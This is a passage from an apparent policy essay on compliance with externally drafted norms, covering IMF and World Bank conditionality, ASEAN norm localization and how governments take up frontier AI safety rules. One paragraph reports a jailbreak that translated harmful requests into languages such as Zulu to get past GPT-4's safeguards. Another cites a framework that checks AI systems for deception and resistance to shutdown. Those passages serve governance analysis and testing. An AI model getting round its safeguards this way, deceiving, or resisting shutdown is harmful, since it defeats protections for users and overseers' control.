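Pressure works best on states that want something the drafters control. The eastern candidates wanted membership, and small financial centres needed access to foreign banks. The FATF has kept Iran and North Korea on its blacklist for years with much less effect, since sanctions had already cut them off from much of the financial system.

The pressure also has to apply to the rule in question. In Hungary and Poland, governments weakened courts and other checks on their power. Börzel and Sedelmeier argue that such governments can breach the EU's democratic principles while obeying most of its ordinary laws to keep the benefits of membership. The Commission can routinely prosecute a state for implementing a directive late, but the treaty procedure for punishing a breach of democratic principles is very hard to use. Hungary fits this account better than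 Poland, whose record on ordinary EU law had also become poor.

Even routine enforcement has limits. Falkner (2018), in *A causal loop?*, describes non-compliance that continues after the Court has ruled, and a Commission with limited capacity to pursue it. Pressure that rewards visible steps will mostly produce those steps, and a directive's text, a capital ratio or a money-laundering statute is easier to check from abroad than the conduct of an inspector or a bank.

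States that take no part in drafting an AI safety norm would face pressure like that on new EU members or small tax havens only if the drafters were prepared to withhold something those states need, such as advanced chips or access to a large market. The Paris Call offers nothing of this kind and has no body to inspect its signatories. A government that joined it later could publish a testing rule and leave it unenforced, with less risk of being found out than those states faced.

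## Do governments carry out reforms they chose better than reforms set by lenders?

Governments that borrow in a crisis have to accept much of what the lender asks, as candidates for EU membership did. In 1980 the World Bank, which had mostly financed projects such as roads and dams, began what economists call adjustment lending, which gives governments loans in return for policy changes such as lower tariffs or the sale of state companies. The Bank pays these loans in instalments that depend on specified policies, a practice called conditionality. The IMF does the same when it lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency.

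By the 1990s many economists thought the conditions lenders attached to loans were failing, because governments took the money and left the reforms unfinished. Paul Collier argued in 1997 that some governments had chosen to reform and others hadn't, largely regardless of aid. A year later, outside evaluators of IMF lending to poor countries reported that officials there felt they had lost control of their own policies. The lenders responded by promoting country ownership, meaning a government's own commitment to a reform programme rather than acceptance under pressure. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank told poor borrowers to write their own strategies, and in 2002 the IMF made ownership a principle of its guidelines on conditionality.

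Most of the evidence concerns whether governments are committed to a reform, and a government can be committed to a policy that someone else drafted. So even if governments carry out the reforms they are committed to, they might not carry out those they helped to write.

### Which World Bank loans succeeded

The World Bank economists Dollar and Svensson (1998) gave this idea much of its statistical support in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programs?* Their database covers 220 reform programmes, but their main comparisons use 182 loans for which they had nearly all the data.

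The study used success ratings from the World Bank's Operations Evaluation Department, which reports to the Bank's board rather than its managers. The evaluators asked whether a programme had achieved its larger aim, such as freer trade, rather than whether the government had met each condition. They judged 117 loans successes and 65 failures. The ratings depend on the evaluators' judgment, and they don't show what a government would have done without the loan.

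Domestic politics predicted the ratings fairly well. Elected governments received half of the successful loans but 32 percent of the failed ones. This implies that about 74 percent of loans to elected governments succeeded, compared with 57 percent of loans to other governments. Loans failed more often in countries with frequent government crises, deep ethnic divisions or long-serving leaders. In the model, a recently elected government had a 95 percent chance of success, other things being equal, and an authoritarian leader 13 years into power had about a 65 percent chance.

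A model with only these political factors classified 75 percent of the loans correctly, compared with 64 percent for guessing that every loan would succeed. Adding the country's income, population and region didn't improve the predictions.

Dollar and Svensson also found that successful and failed loans were nearly the same size and carried nearly the same number of conditions, but that failed loans had received about 50 percent more supervision from Bank staff. Either supervision did harm, or staff spent more time on loans that were already in trouble.

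Troubled loans could produce the pattern even if supervision had no effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 loans run into trouble and 40 percent of those succeed, compared with 80 percent of the other 60. If staff concentrate their supervision on the troubled loans, the more heavily supervised loans will succeed less often.

| | Loans in trouble that succeed | Other loans that succeed | All loans that succeed |
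|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy supervision | 12 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Light supervision | 4 of 10 | 40 of 50 | 44 of 60 (73%) |

Heavily supervised loans do much worse, but Dollar and Svensson found that supervision had no effect on success. Staff may spend more time on loans that are already failing, which would distort a simple comparison. Dollar and Svensson therefore first predicted how much staff time a loan would receive from traits such as the country's region, population and income. These traits influence how the Bank allocates its staff, but they had little connection with success once the model included politics. Dollar and Svensson then tested whether loans with more predicted staff time did better. A loan's later troubles don't affect the prediction, so they can't distort the result.

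With this correction, neither preparation nor supervision was detectably linked to success. The Bank had put more preparation into reforms that were likely to succeed and more supervision into those that were likely to fail. But the method leaves out much of the variation in staff time, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Dollar and Svensson concluded that the role of adjustment lending is "to identify reformers not to create them". They recommended that the World Bank use this selection effect by choosing its borrowers more carefully. They thought a loan could help a sincere reformer by making its promises harder to abandon, but they couldn't test this because they had no data on reform programmes without loans.

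Their results are weaker evidence about conditions that a lender enforces, because almost all adjustment loans paid out in full whether or not the government had met the conditions. In the 1980s the Bank approved four loans to Zambia, worth $212 million in total, and cancelled less than 2 percent of the money, although its evaluators rated three of the four as failures. The EU, by contrast, could credibly threaten to keep out candidates that did not meet its entry conditions.

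### IMF programmes that break down

The IMF reviews its programmes at fixed intervals and stops paying a government that has missed an important condition, unless the IMF's Executive Board grants a waiver. In *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (2003), Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues used these interruptions, the share of conditions met and the share of the money paid out to measure how far governments had carried out their programmes.

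*The Implementation of IMF Programmes*, a research review by Bird (2003), describes a study of 170 IMF programmes approved between 1992 and 1998. Of these, 44 percent broke down permanently, and 70 percent had at least a minor interruption. Governments met an average of 76 percent of conditions, but this figure overstates compliance because the database leaves out programmes that the IMF had cancelled.

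The results resembled Dollar and Svensson's. Programmes did worse where special interests were strong in parliament, the bureaucracy was inefficient, or the country was politically unstable or ethnically divided. Neither the amount of IMF staff time nor the number and type of conditions made a material difference.

Other researchers agreed that politics mattered but disagreed about how. Bird reports that one study found autocracies better at carrying out programmes, another found democracies better, and Mourmouras and colleagues found no difference. A study of 77 programmes found no link between special interests and implementation. Another, covering 104 countries, found few political factors that mattered consistently, though interruptions seemed more likely before elections. *Stop Interrupting*, which covers 1992 to 2004, links breakdowns to trade openness, the size of the loan and the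 presence of veto players (actors who can block a reform). A researcher who tests enough political variables will probably find some that appear to matter, so the broad claim that domestic politics decides whether programmes are carried out is safer than any claim about which political factors matter.

*Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2022) challenges even the broad claim. It covers 668 programmes approved between 1980 and 2009, of which 371 broke down at least once and 241 never resumed. Programmes with more binding conditions in their first year were more likely to break down permanently. Elections, changes of political system and government ideology had no significant link with breakdown.

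The size of the effect depends on the method. In the simple comparison, programmes with one standard deviation more conditions (a typical difference between programmes) were at least 2.4 percent more likely to break down permanently. When Reinsberg and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the IMF sets conditions according to how risky it thinks a borrower is, the figure rose to at least 11.5 percent. These results conflict with the earlier finding that the number of conditions doesn't matter. The newer data cover about four times as many programmes and three decades instead of seven years, which is a reason to give them more weight. But the models still explain only a small part of why some programmes collapse and others don't.

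Reinsberg and colleagues blame the way the IMF drafts its programmes. The department for the borrower's region writes a blueprint, and other departments add the policies they care about. An IMF team negotiates with the government only after that. Staff told the researchers that colleagues tended to settle disagreements by making a programme more ambitious, since appealing to senior management looked bad. IMF officials who add a condition don't have to carry it out, and their reputations suffer little if the programme fails. A 1990s loan to Indonesia contained 117 conditions, and the IMF's historian later said that nobody had expected the country to meet them all. Reinsberg and colleagues couldn't test this explanation directly, because every programme goes through the same process.

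If this explanation is right, a borrower with more influence over the text might have complied more because it had removed conditions it couldn't meet, or equally ones it merely disliked. Supporters of co-authorship have a different effect of drafting in mind.

*Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, by Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, extended the data to 763 programmes between 1980 and 2015 and found that those relying heavily on market-liberalising reforms were more likely to break down. After a breakdown, investors charged the government more to borrow, which Reinsberg and colleagues think helps to explain why so many countries return to the IMF for another loan. If so, governments are abandoning contentious reforms even though doing so raises their borrowing costs and makes them more likely to need the IMF again.

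The IMF's last completed review of its conditions covered programmes between September 2011 and the end of 2017. Its 2019 summary recommended tying programmes to national reform plans to keep officials and citizens committed to them. The IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025) describes a new review of 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024. The staff's guiding questions include whether programmes take account of each country's circumstances and how the IMF could explain them better to citizens, but not who should write the programmes. The public consultation closed in May 2026 with 83 responses (IMF, 2026), and by early December the IMF's page on the review gave no conclusion from the Executive Board.

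*Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a submission to the review by researchers at Boston University, says that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans, and on easier terms. Some borrowers may therefore influence their conditions through alliances without drafting them.

### Ownership as a label for success

Evaluators who see a government carry out a programme may conclude that it owned the programme, and then credit that ownership for the success. Johnson's *Country Ownership of Reform Programs and the Implications for Conditionality* cites a warning about this circularity from a 1993 World Bank study by two other researchers, John Johnson and Sulaiman Wasty. A definition of ownership avoids the problem only if researchers can apply it before they know how the programme turned out.

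Khan and Sharma, two IMF economists, called a programme owned if its policies resemble those the country would have chosen without the IMF. That isn't circular, because what a country would have done doesn't depend on whether the programme succeeded. Konstantinidis and Reinsberg, in *Government Ownership of IFI Conditionality Programs*, tried to measure it. For each borrower they build an artificial comparison country, a weighted mix of countries that did not face the same conditions but had similar characteristics beforehand. They then calculate:

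ownership = −|actual reform − expected reform| / expected reform

If a country's trade policy reaches 60 on a scale of openness and its artificial twin reaches 50, ownership is −0.2. A perfectly owned programme would score zero, but so would one whose government ignored every condition and carried on as before. Konstantinidis and Reinsberg therefore left out interrupted programmes and assumed that the remaining governments had complied.

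But this definition has a larger problem. A programme that asks only for what the country would have done anyway has no depth, so saying that governments carry out such programmes is close to saying that they keep shallow promises. Downs and colleagues warned about the same problem with treaties.

A 2001 IMF report instead defined ownership as officials' willing acceptance of responsibility for policies they understand to be achievable and in the country's interest. James Boughton, then the IMF's historian, used nearly the same wording. Under this definition, ownership remains worth studying because officials can accept responsibility for deep reforms. But what officials privately accept is hard to observe, and when a programme fails, an evaluator can always decide that the officials never really accepted it.

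Omotunde Johnson, who had retired from the IMF, argued that a country owns a programme when its representatives freely chose it and its citizens accept full responsibility for the results. He insisted that nobody can infer ownership from whether the government carried out the programme. He thought the evidence should come from earlier policies, public commitments, or a vote in parliament or a referendum.

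Johnson saw no necessary correlation between how actively a country takes part in designing a programme and how far it owns that programme, since citizens care more about being heard and choosing freely than about who does the design. In his view, ownership leads a country to take part in the design and then to carry out the programme, so active participation signals commitment that already existed. If the same is true of treaties, the states that help draft them would be the ones already willing to comply.

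### Evidence about who started the reform

Most of the loan studies can't test Johnson's view, because they measure domestic politics and don't record who wrote the programme. An elected government or a dictator may write the programme or sign one that Bank staff prepared. The studies are therefore better evidence that willing governments carry out reforms than that drafting a programme makes a government more willing to carry it out.

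In a 1993 study, John Johnson and Wasty scored 81 World Bank loans to 38 countries on four aspects of ownership: who had initiated the programme, how convinced senior officials were, how visibly political leaders supported it, and how hard the government had tried to build wider support. A government got the top score for initiative if it had started the programme and carried it out itself, and the bottom score if the Bank had prepared the programme and gone ahead despite serious disagreements. According to Tsikata's *Owning Economic Reforms* (2001), ownership strongly predicted the outcome in 73 percent of cases. The commitment of political leaders mattered most, more than who had initiated the programme.

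Tsikata notes that researchers usually score ownership after the results are known, so an evaluator who knows that a programme succeeded may remember its leaders as more committed than they were. Dollar and Svensson avoid this problem by looking at whether the government won an election, which doesn't depend on anyone's view of the loan.

Tsikata's cases show that a government can be committed to reforms without wide participation, and that writing its own programme doesn't guarantee success. Ghana's military government, which seized power in 1981, turned to the IMF and the World Bank after its Libyan and Soviet friends advised that it had little choice. A small economic team ran the reforms, which the government at first pursued with conviction. Tanzania, which had fallen out with both lenders, relied on its own experts and launched a home-grown survival programme in 1981. The programme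 didn't address the economy's main weaknesses, and the government abandoned it.

In 1995 Ghana introduced a value-added tax with little consultation, and withdrew it after unrest. Three years later, after consultations and a much broader public information campaign, the government brought the tax back at 10 percent instead of the 15 percent originally proposed. Consultation may have made the tax more acceptable, but the lower rate may have too.

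Governments can also carry out reforms without being committed to them. In July 2015 the Greek government agreed to a third rescue loan from its eurozone partners, days after voters had rejected an earlier draft of the terms. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras said he did not believe in the text but had to implement it. Parliament approved the agreement with 222 of 300 votes, and Greece completed the programme in August 2018. Johnson would count such a large majority as a sign of acceptance, but it can also reflect a lack of alternatives.

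Bird explains such cases by arguing that a government continues with a programme as long as it values the remaining money more than avoiding the next reform. Some governments promise more than they intend to deliver in order to get the first payment. Others intend to finish but give up when exports fall or opposition grows. Commitment makes a government less reluctant to reform, but a large enough reward can lead a government to reform without it, as when Greece wanted to keep its place in the eurozone.

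### When lenders told governments to write the plan

In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank tried to give governments ownership of their reforms by requiring them to write the plans themselves. Poor countries that wanted debt relief or cheap loans had to prepare a poverty reduction strategy paper after consulting their citizens. Staff of the two lenders then assessed each paper, and both boards discussed it.

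Uganda wrote a poverty reduction plan in 1997, and the lenders accepted a revised version in 2000. The World Bank's evaluation department, in *The Poverty Reduction Strategy Initiative* (2004), found that the approach had helped most where governments already had firm leadership over their planning and aid. Most other governments had focused more on completing a document that would bring in money than on improving how they made decisions. The IMF's evaluators reported the same year that the process had seldom led to serious debate about alternative economic policies outside a narrow circle of officials.

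These findings fit Johnson's view that commitment comes before participation. But the strategy papers were a poor test of full authorship, because the lenders still judged the result. A ministry that knew what the IMF would approve had good reason to propose it and present it as the ministry's own plan. The evaluators also had no proper comparison group, because the lenders required the papers from nearly all their poor borrowers at about the same time.

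In 2005 more than 100 governments and aid organisations endorsed the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, which made ownership the first of its five principles. Recipients promised to lead their own development strategies, and donors promised to follow those strategies and send more of their aid through recipients' own budgets and accounting systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracked progress against 13 targets for 2010, of which participants met one. It measured ownership by whether the World Bank, one of the recipients' lenders, rated a country's strategy as sound and workable. By that measure, 37 percent of the recipients surveyed qualified, against a target of 75 percent.

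An independent evaluation published in 2011 found that ownership had advanced furthest of the five principles, and that recipients had generally done more than donors to change their practices. Donor governments had led the drafting, although some recipients took part. If authorship were the main reason for compliance, donors should have complied better than recipients. The comparison isn't exact, because the two sides had promised different things, and recipients risked losing aid while donors risked little more than criticism.

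### Villages that plan their own water supply

Aid agencies also ask people to help plan the projects they will use, and the evidence for participation is stronger there. *Does Participation Improve Performance?* (Isham, Narayan and Pritchett, 1995) compared 121 rural water projects, using ratings of how much the intended users took part and how well each project worked.

Sceptics had raised the same doubts about participation that apply to ownership. The ratings were subjective, so someone impressed by a project might rate everything about it highly, including participation. Villagers might also join in because a project was already going well. Isham, Narayan and Pritchett addressed each objection statistically and still concluded that participation had caused better results. They thought that errors in the ratings had, if anything, made the benefit look smaller than it was. But nobody had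 assigned participation at random, so project managers may have involved villagers most where cooperation was already easy.

Unlike most treaty negotiators, a villager who helps decide where a pump should stand will also use it and may have to repair it.

Mansuri and Rao were more cautious in *Localizing Development* (2013), a World Bank review of nearly 500 studies. They distinguished organic participation, which people organise for themselves, from induced participation, which a government or donor organises for them. Induced participation often had modest benefits, and the people who took part tended to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours. It worked best where higher levels of government supported communities and held local leaders to account. Participation in poverty reduction strategies was also induced, with lenders organising it for governments rather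 than villagers.

Whether participation helps also depends on the kind of decision. *Is Increasing Community Participation Always a Good Thing?* (Khwaja 2004) studied small infrastructure projects in Baltistan, in northern Pakistan. Projects tended to be better maintained when villagers took part in non-technical decisions, such as which project to choose, but worse maintained when they took part in technical ones. An AI safety norm involves both kinds of decision, since drafters must choose which harms matter most and how to test whether a model could cause them.

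## Can a state that was absent from the drafting make a norm its own later?

A government that had no part in drafting a norm can still rework it for use at home. In this process, called norm localization, local people take the initiative. If officials and citizens come to treat the reworked version as their own, the government's absence from the drafting matters less. Lenders hoped for something similar when they told governments to write their own poverty reduction strategies, but the lenders kept the power to judge the result.

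In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Acharya took the concept of localization from historians of early Southeast Asia. The Dutch historian Jacob van Leur argued that local rulers sought out Hindu ideas of kingship because these strengthened their authority, whereas some had thought that Indian conquerors or merchants brought the ideas to the region. The rulers kept an older belief that a king's power came from his own spiritual energy. Later historians thought van Leur had overstated the local role, but his work changed how they wrote about the region.

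### From resistance to adaptation

In Acharya's account, local actors usually resist an outside norm at first, because they doubt its usefulness or fear that it will undermine their existing arrangements. They are then likely to rework the norm if they still value those arrangements but find them inadequate to new problems. If people have already turned against a local practice, they may replace it altogether. Acharya cites the campaign against foot-binding in China, which succeeded because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve women's status. A campaign against female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s failed because nationalists saw the practice as part of their culture.

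Next, some local people take up the norm and present it as useful to their own society. Acharya thinks they succeed only if others don't see them as "stooges" of outside forces. These advocates then adapt the norm by grafting (linking it to a rule that people already accept) and pruning (cutting the parts that don't fit). Grafting requires something suitable to link the norm to. In the last stage, new institutions appear in which the local tradition is still visible, and it gains recognition abroad.

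Acharya distinguishes this process from evasion by requiring that pruning leave the norm's "core attributes" intact and that the change be voluntary, whereas other kinds of adaptation may be tactical or partly forced. But he gives no rule for deciding which attributes are core.

### Two proposals in Southeast Asia

Acharya compared two proposals to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. The first came from outside ASEAN, when Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders called between 1986 and 1990 for an Asia-Pacific security organisation modelled on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe. The conference's members had accepted binding duties to be open about their military activities, and allowed intrusive checks. ASEAN governments preferred informal cooperation and feared losing their identity. Ali Alatas, Indonesia's former foreign minister, later said: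 "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia."

A network of research institutes from five ASEAN countries then worked with Western scholars to recast the idea as "cooperative security". They kept the inclusion of potential adversaries and the rejection of deterrence, but dropped the legal obligations and the link between security and how governments treat their citizens. The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 and included China, Russia and the United States. It had no secretariat, its annual ministerial meetings took place only in ASEAN countries, and its measures were voluntary.

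The second proposal came from Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, after the financial crisis of 1997. ASEAN members did not interfere in one another's domestic affairs. Pitsuwan wanted them to be able to discuss those affairs openly when the effects harmed neighbouring countries. Western arguments for humanitarian intervention influenced his idea, but he left out coercion and sanctions, and his officials replaced the name "constructive intervention" with the milder "flexible engagement". His ASEAN colleagues still rejected the proposal in July 1998. ASEAN later created a group of three ministers to respond to crises, but told it to stay out of members' internal affairs.

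| | Cooperative security | Flexible engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Norm it challenged | Keeping outside powers out of the region, which members already doubted | Non-interference, which members credited with preventing war between them |
| Local advocates | A network of research institutes | Two politicians whom colleagues saw as agents of the West |
| Existing norms to graft it onto | ASEAN's refusal to become a military pact, and an Indonesian doctrine of regional resilience | None |
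| Expected effect on ASEAN | A leading role in a forum with the great powers | Damage to ASEAN and the new forum |

The comparison includes a proposal that failed, which is rare in this literature. It also counts against the idea that powerful states decide which norms spread, since the United States at first opposed the proposal that succeeded, and Western governments were pressing for a more interventionist ASEAN. But all four conditions favoured the successful proposal and none favoured the failed one, so the comparison can't show which condition mattered.

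Rulers' interests could explain the outcome as well. Governments such as those of Burma and Vietnam had good reason to fear open comment on their domestic affairs, while a security forum without a human rights agenda didn't threaten them. Acharya replies that the non-interference norm already incorporated those interests, and that democratic Thailand and the Philippines stayed loyal to ASEAN after losing the argument. But if the local norm protected the rulers, an observer can't tell whether a government was defending the norm or its rulers.

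Pitsuwan's proposal failed even though he was an ASEAN insider, while ASEAN accepted a proposal from outsiders after local experts rewrote it. This suggests that the chance to rework a text matters more than where it came from. However, ASEAN's members helped found the forum and set its rules before it first met, so they were present early in a new regional negotiation rather than adopting a finished European text.

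Acharya also measured changes in ASEAN's tasks and institutions, not compliance. The ASEAN Regional Forum planned to move from building confidence to preventing conflicts and then to resolving them, which ASEAN more mildly called "elaboration of approaches to conflicts". Three decades later, it has made little progress beyond the first stage.

### Keeping the label and losing the content

Whether ASEAN kept the European norm depends on which part of the norm was its core. In the forum, ASEAN kept the practice of talking to adversaries but removed inspection, which let governments check what their adversaries told them. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* argues that people in different places draw different expectations from the same norm, and that when a norm changes, so does what counts as compliance. A researcher who lets each government define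 the norm will therefore find compliance almost everywhere.

ASEAN's human rights commission shows how far states can change a norm when they adapt it. Member states set it up in 2009, but it decides by consensus, so a government accused of abuses can block action. ASEAN's 2012 human rights declaration also says that rights must be considered "in the regional and national context". The result resembles the banking standards that governments adopted only on paper after the Asian financial crisis, except that here governments presented the changes as respect for local values.

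The sociologist Peggy Levitt and the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry described a dilemma behind such cases in *Vernacularization on the Ground* (2009). They studied women's organisations in China, India, Peru and the United States that translated global ideas about women's rights into local terms. Ideas that sounded familiar won support more easily but did less to challenge existing power relations. Their work suggests judging a translation by whether it still gives people a claim against those with power over them. Merry had earlier described women's courts in the Indian state of Gujarat, where local women heard cases of marital violence. The setting resembled a village council, but the judges treated violence against a wife as a violation of her rights.

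In *Global Norms with a Local Face* (2017), Zimmermann studies Guatemala after its civil war, when foreign governments and organisations were promoting the rule of law there. She calls the result localization when a norm is neither rejected nor fully adopted. To identify the result, she follows the norm from public debate into law and then into practice. She asks who decided on any departure from the global standard and how open the decision was, rather than treating every departure as failure.

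One of her cases was the right of access to public information. Some foreign and local campaigners promoted it as a way to uncover wartime abuses, and others as a way to fight corruption. Both groups accepted departures from the global standard once they met resistance, and a more inclusive dialogue eventually reshaped the norm. Zimmermann found that local actors had less room to reshape a global norm when it was more precise. In 1996, Guatemala's Congress passed a children's rights code that closely followed the UN convention, but religious and conservative groups objected that it weakened parents' authority. Congress postponed the code repeatedly and replaced it in 2003 with a law that gave more weight to the family.

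Zimmermann also examined Guatemala's international commission against impunity, the failure to punish serious crimes. In 2004, the country's Constitutional Court objected to the first plan, which let the commission prosecute cases itself. Under the version agreed in 2006, the commission had to work with Guatemalan prosecutors in Guatemalan courts. It lost a power that its designers had thought important, but its investigations still helped to bring down President Otto Pérez Molina in 2015. His successor, Jimmy Morales, whom the commission had also investigated, ended its mandate in 2019. The adapted commission kept its function, judging by its results rather than its resemblance to the first plan.

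### What the case studies can show

Researchers in this field mostly write histories of norms that somebody adopted, because a norm that everyone ignored leaves little to study. Suppose 40 of 100 absent states rework a norm, 60 adopt it unchanged, and three quarters of each group comply. Histories of the 40 would include 30 successes that could plausibly be credited to local authorship, even though reworking the norm made no difference. Researchers may also judge how well a norm fitted local beliefs after they know whether people accepted it, a circularity also found in studies of country ownership.

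A statistical study by Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard (2003) comes closer to testing the idea. It compared 49 countries, many of which had taken their legal systems from abroad. Legal institutions worked better in countries that had adapted the imported law or already knew its principles than in countries where neither was true. This mattered more than whether the law came from, for example, England or France. But the study can't show that adaptation alone helped, because it combined adaptation with familiarity. Colonial powers also imposed law on many countries in the second group, and a country with capable lawyers may find it easier both to adapt a law and to apply it.

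There is therefore fairly good evidence that governments accept norms more readily when they can rework them, but only weak evidence that they then comply better. A government that reworks a norm after it has been drafted can change what the norm requires at home, but it can't add a duty for anyone else. India's own interpretation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, could not have obliged the nuclear powers to disarm.

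### Writing rules of one's own

States can respond to that limit by making their own rules. In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011), Acharya called this norm subsidiarity, which he defined as local actors creating rules to protect their autonomy from more powerful actors who dominate, neglect or abuse them. His main case is resistance to Cold War alliances, especially the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), which the United States helped to found in 1954. In 1955, Asian and African governments meeting in Bandung, Indonesia, endorsed abstaining from defence pacts that served the big powers' interests. Only two Southeast Asian states, Thailand and the Philippines, joined SEATO.

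A rule of this kind isn't adapted from a foreign rule that it could be used to evade, so the test is whether it protects autonomy, and whose autonomy it protects. Non-interference protected small states from large ones, but it also protected rulers from criticism of how they treated their citizens.

*Circular Dynamics of International Norms and Institutions* (2025) uses two cases concerning impunity to argue that local versions of norms often spread to other places and into international norms. A state that missed the first negotiation may therefore influence the next text, though this usually takes years.

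The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 borrows some language from the EU's AI Act but classifies risks differently (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*). It has four categories: environmental harm, such as electronic waste and pressure on water supplies; system-level problems, such as bias; structural problems, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI; and threats to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. The environmental category reflects Africa's experience of foreign mining and oil companies.

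The strategy is non-binding, though it could be the basis for a later binding agreement. By July 2025, 13 African countries had national AI strategies or draft policies, according to Okolo and Raji. These documents address harms that frontier safety norms have tended to leave out. But none of the strategy's four categories, as Okolo and Raji describe them, covers a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or that resists human control.

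ASEAN's governments published a guide to AI governance in February 2024, drawing heavily on an earlier framework from Singapore, and extended it to generative AI in 2025. They chose to make the guide voluntary, like the ASEAN Regional Forum, although EU officials had urged Asian governments to follow the EU's binding approach. Vietnam went further on its own and passed a binding AI law in December 2025.

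### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The most detailed evidence on how governments have taken up frontier safety norms comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues' *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). They examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, none of which is home to a company that trains models at the frontier. They searched for rules on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and coded 382 provisions in 101 documents published by 30 July 2026.

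Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had rules in at least three of the four areas. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of the binding ones. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted bills with some of the most demanding duties on developers, but had not passed them. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that a revised Chilean text closely followed the EU's AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. Acharya would expect that reaction to a norm that nobody had adapted locally, although companies may just have disliked the costs.

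These governments often added AI rules to existing institutions. About four in five of the 144 public bodies involved existed before they had any role in AI, and many of the rules came from financial supervisors, courts or online-safety regulators. This lets a government act quickly on firms it already supervises, but an existing rule may not cover the new danger. For example, a duty to report data breaches or suspicious payments doesn't help when a model fails in some other way. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority avoided part of this problem by telling firms to report suspicions arising from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

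These figures don't show that governments removed the substance from a strong norm. The main international texts on frontier models were also voluntary, and the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, so a government that issued voluntary guidance may have followed its source faithfully. The figures also don't compare states that took part in drafting with states that didn't. Japan had no binding provision even though it led the G7 talks that produced the Hiroshima Process, a 2023 set of principles for advanced AI, while many African and Asian governments had no part in the main AI negotiations.

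Schwab and colleagues also acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look most complete. They might have coded a local rule as absent if it achieved the same result in an unfamiliar form. They also coded the texts of rules rather than how companies behave. An expert on Japan told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a count of binding laws may understate what Japanese companies do.

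### Could a testing norm survive adaptation?

Testing a frontier model before release is meant to discover dangerous abilities while the developer can still fix the model or withhold it. For that, the test has to examine the right abilities, and the results have to reach someone who can act on them and knows what result is unacceptable. If a government removes any of these conditions, it can still require something called testing, but the testing won't serve that purpose.

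Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation. Six were binding, and only two of those, in the EU and South Korea, applied to the company that built the model. Ninety allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. Most specified a kind of test but not what result would count as failure. Eleven jurisdictions had an official evaluation body, but only the EU's could act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and has no legal power over them.

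South Korea shows that a government can rework a foreign approach and keep it binding. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though a company can argue otherwise. Korea set its threshold ten times higher and also requires that the model be state of the art and its potential impact severe. Korea still ties a developer's legal duties to the scale of its model, but a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rule and not Korea's. Whether Korea adapted the EU's approach or weakened it depends on whether models of that size are dangerous, which can't be determined from either law.

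Local changes can also improve testing. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent in English. Developers have since replaced that model, but a test written only in English would have missed the weakness. In late 2024 Singapore brought together people from nine Asian countries to probe four models for cultural bias in English and their own languages. An African or Southeast Asian government could add such tests without weakening the norm.

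Timing is harder to preserve, because a state without a frontier developer usually gets access to a model after its release and so can test only before local use. The Australian state of New South Wales has done this with a framework that its government agencies must use. It includes questions about whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. An agency that gets a worrying answer can decline to use the system, but the developer can keep selling it elsewhere.

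## Have AI companies kept the commitments they helped to write?

A government can refuse to use a model it distrusts, but the developer decides how to train and test it. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models have made several sets of public promises about training and testing, and some of these companies influenced the wording. Their record is relevant because they make these decisions, but it covers only a few dozen companies, and most of the evidence is what they chose to publish.

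### Who shaped the White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration said it had "secured" the commitments, and the Associated Press (2023) described them as "brokered". Neither word shows who proposed which clause, though both suggest bargaining. Officials also consulted other governments, including those of Brazil, India and Israel, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

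There are two clues to which companies had the most influence on the text. The first is that Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company in May 2023, which gave those four an early chance to affect it. The second is a change in wording described in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, and its examples were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Without that change, a company well behind the leaders would have committed to little by signing.

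The seven companies that signed in July were probably closer to the drafting than the eight that signed later. But signing date is a rough proxy for a company's role in the drafting, as delegation size is for a country's role in drafting a treaty.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

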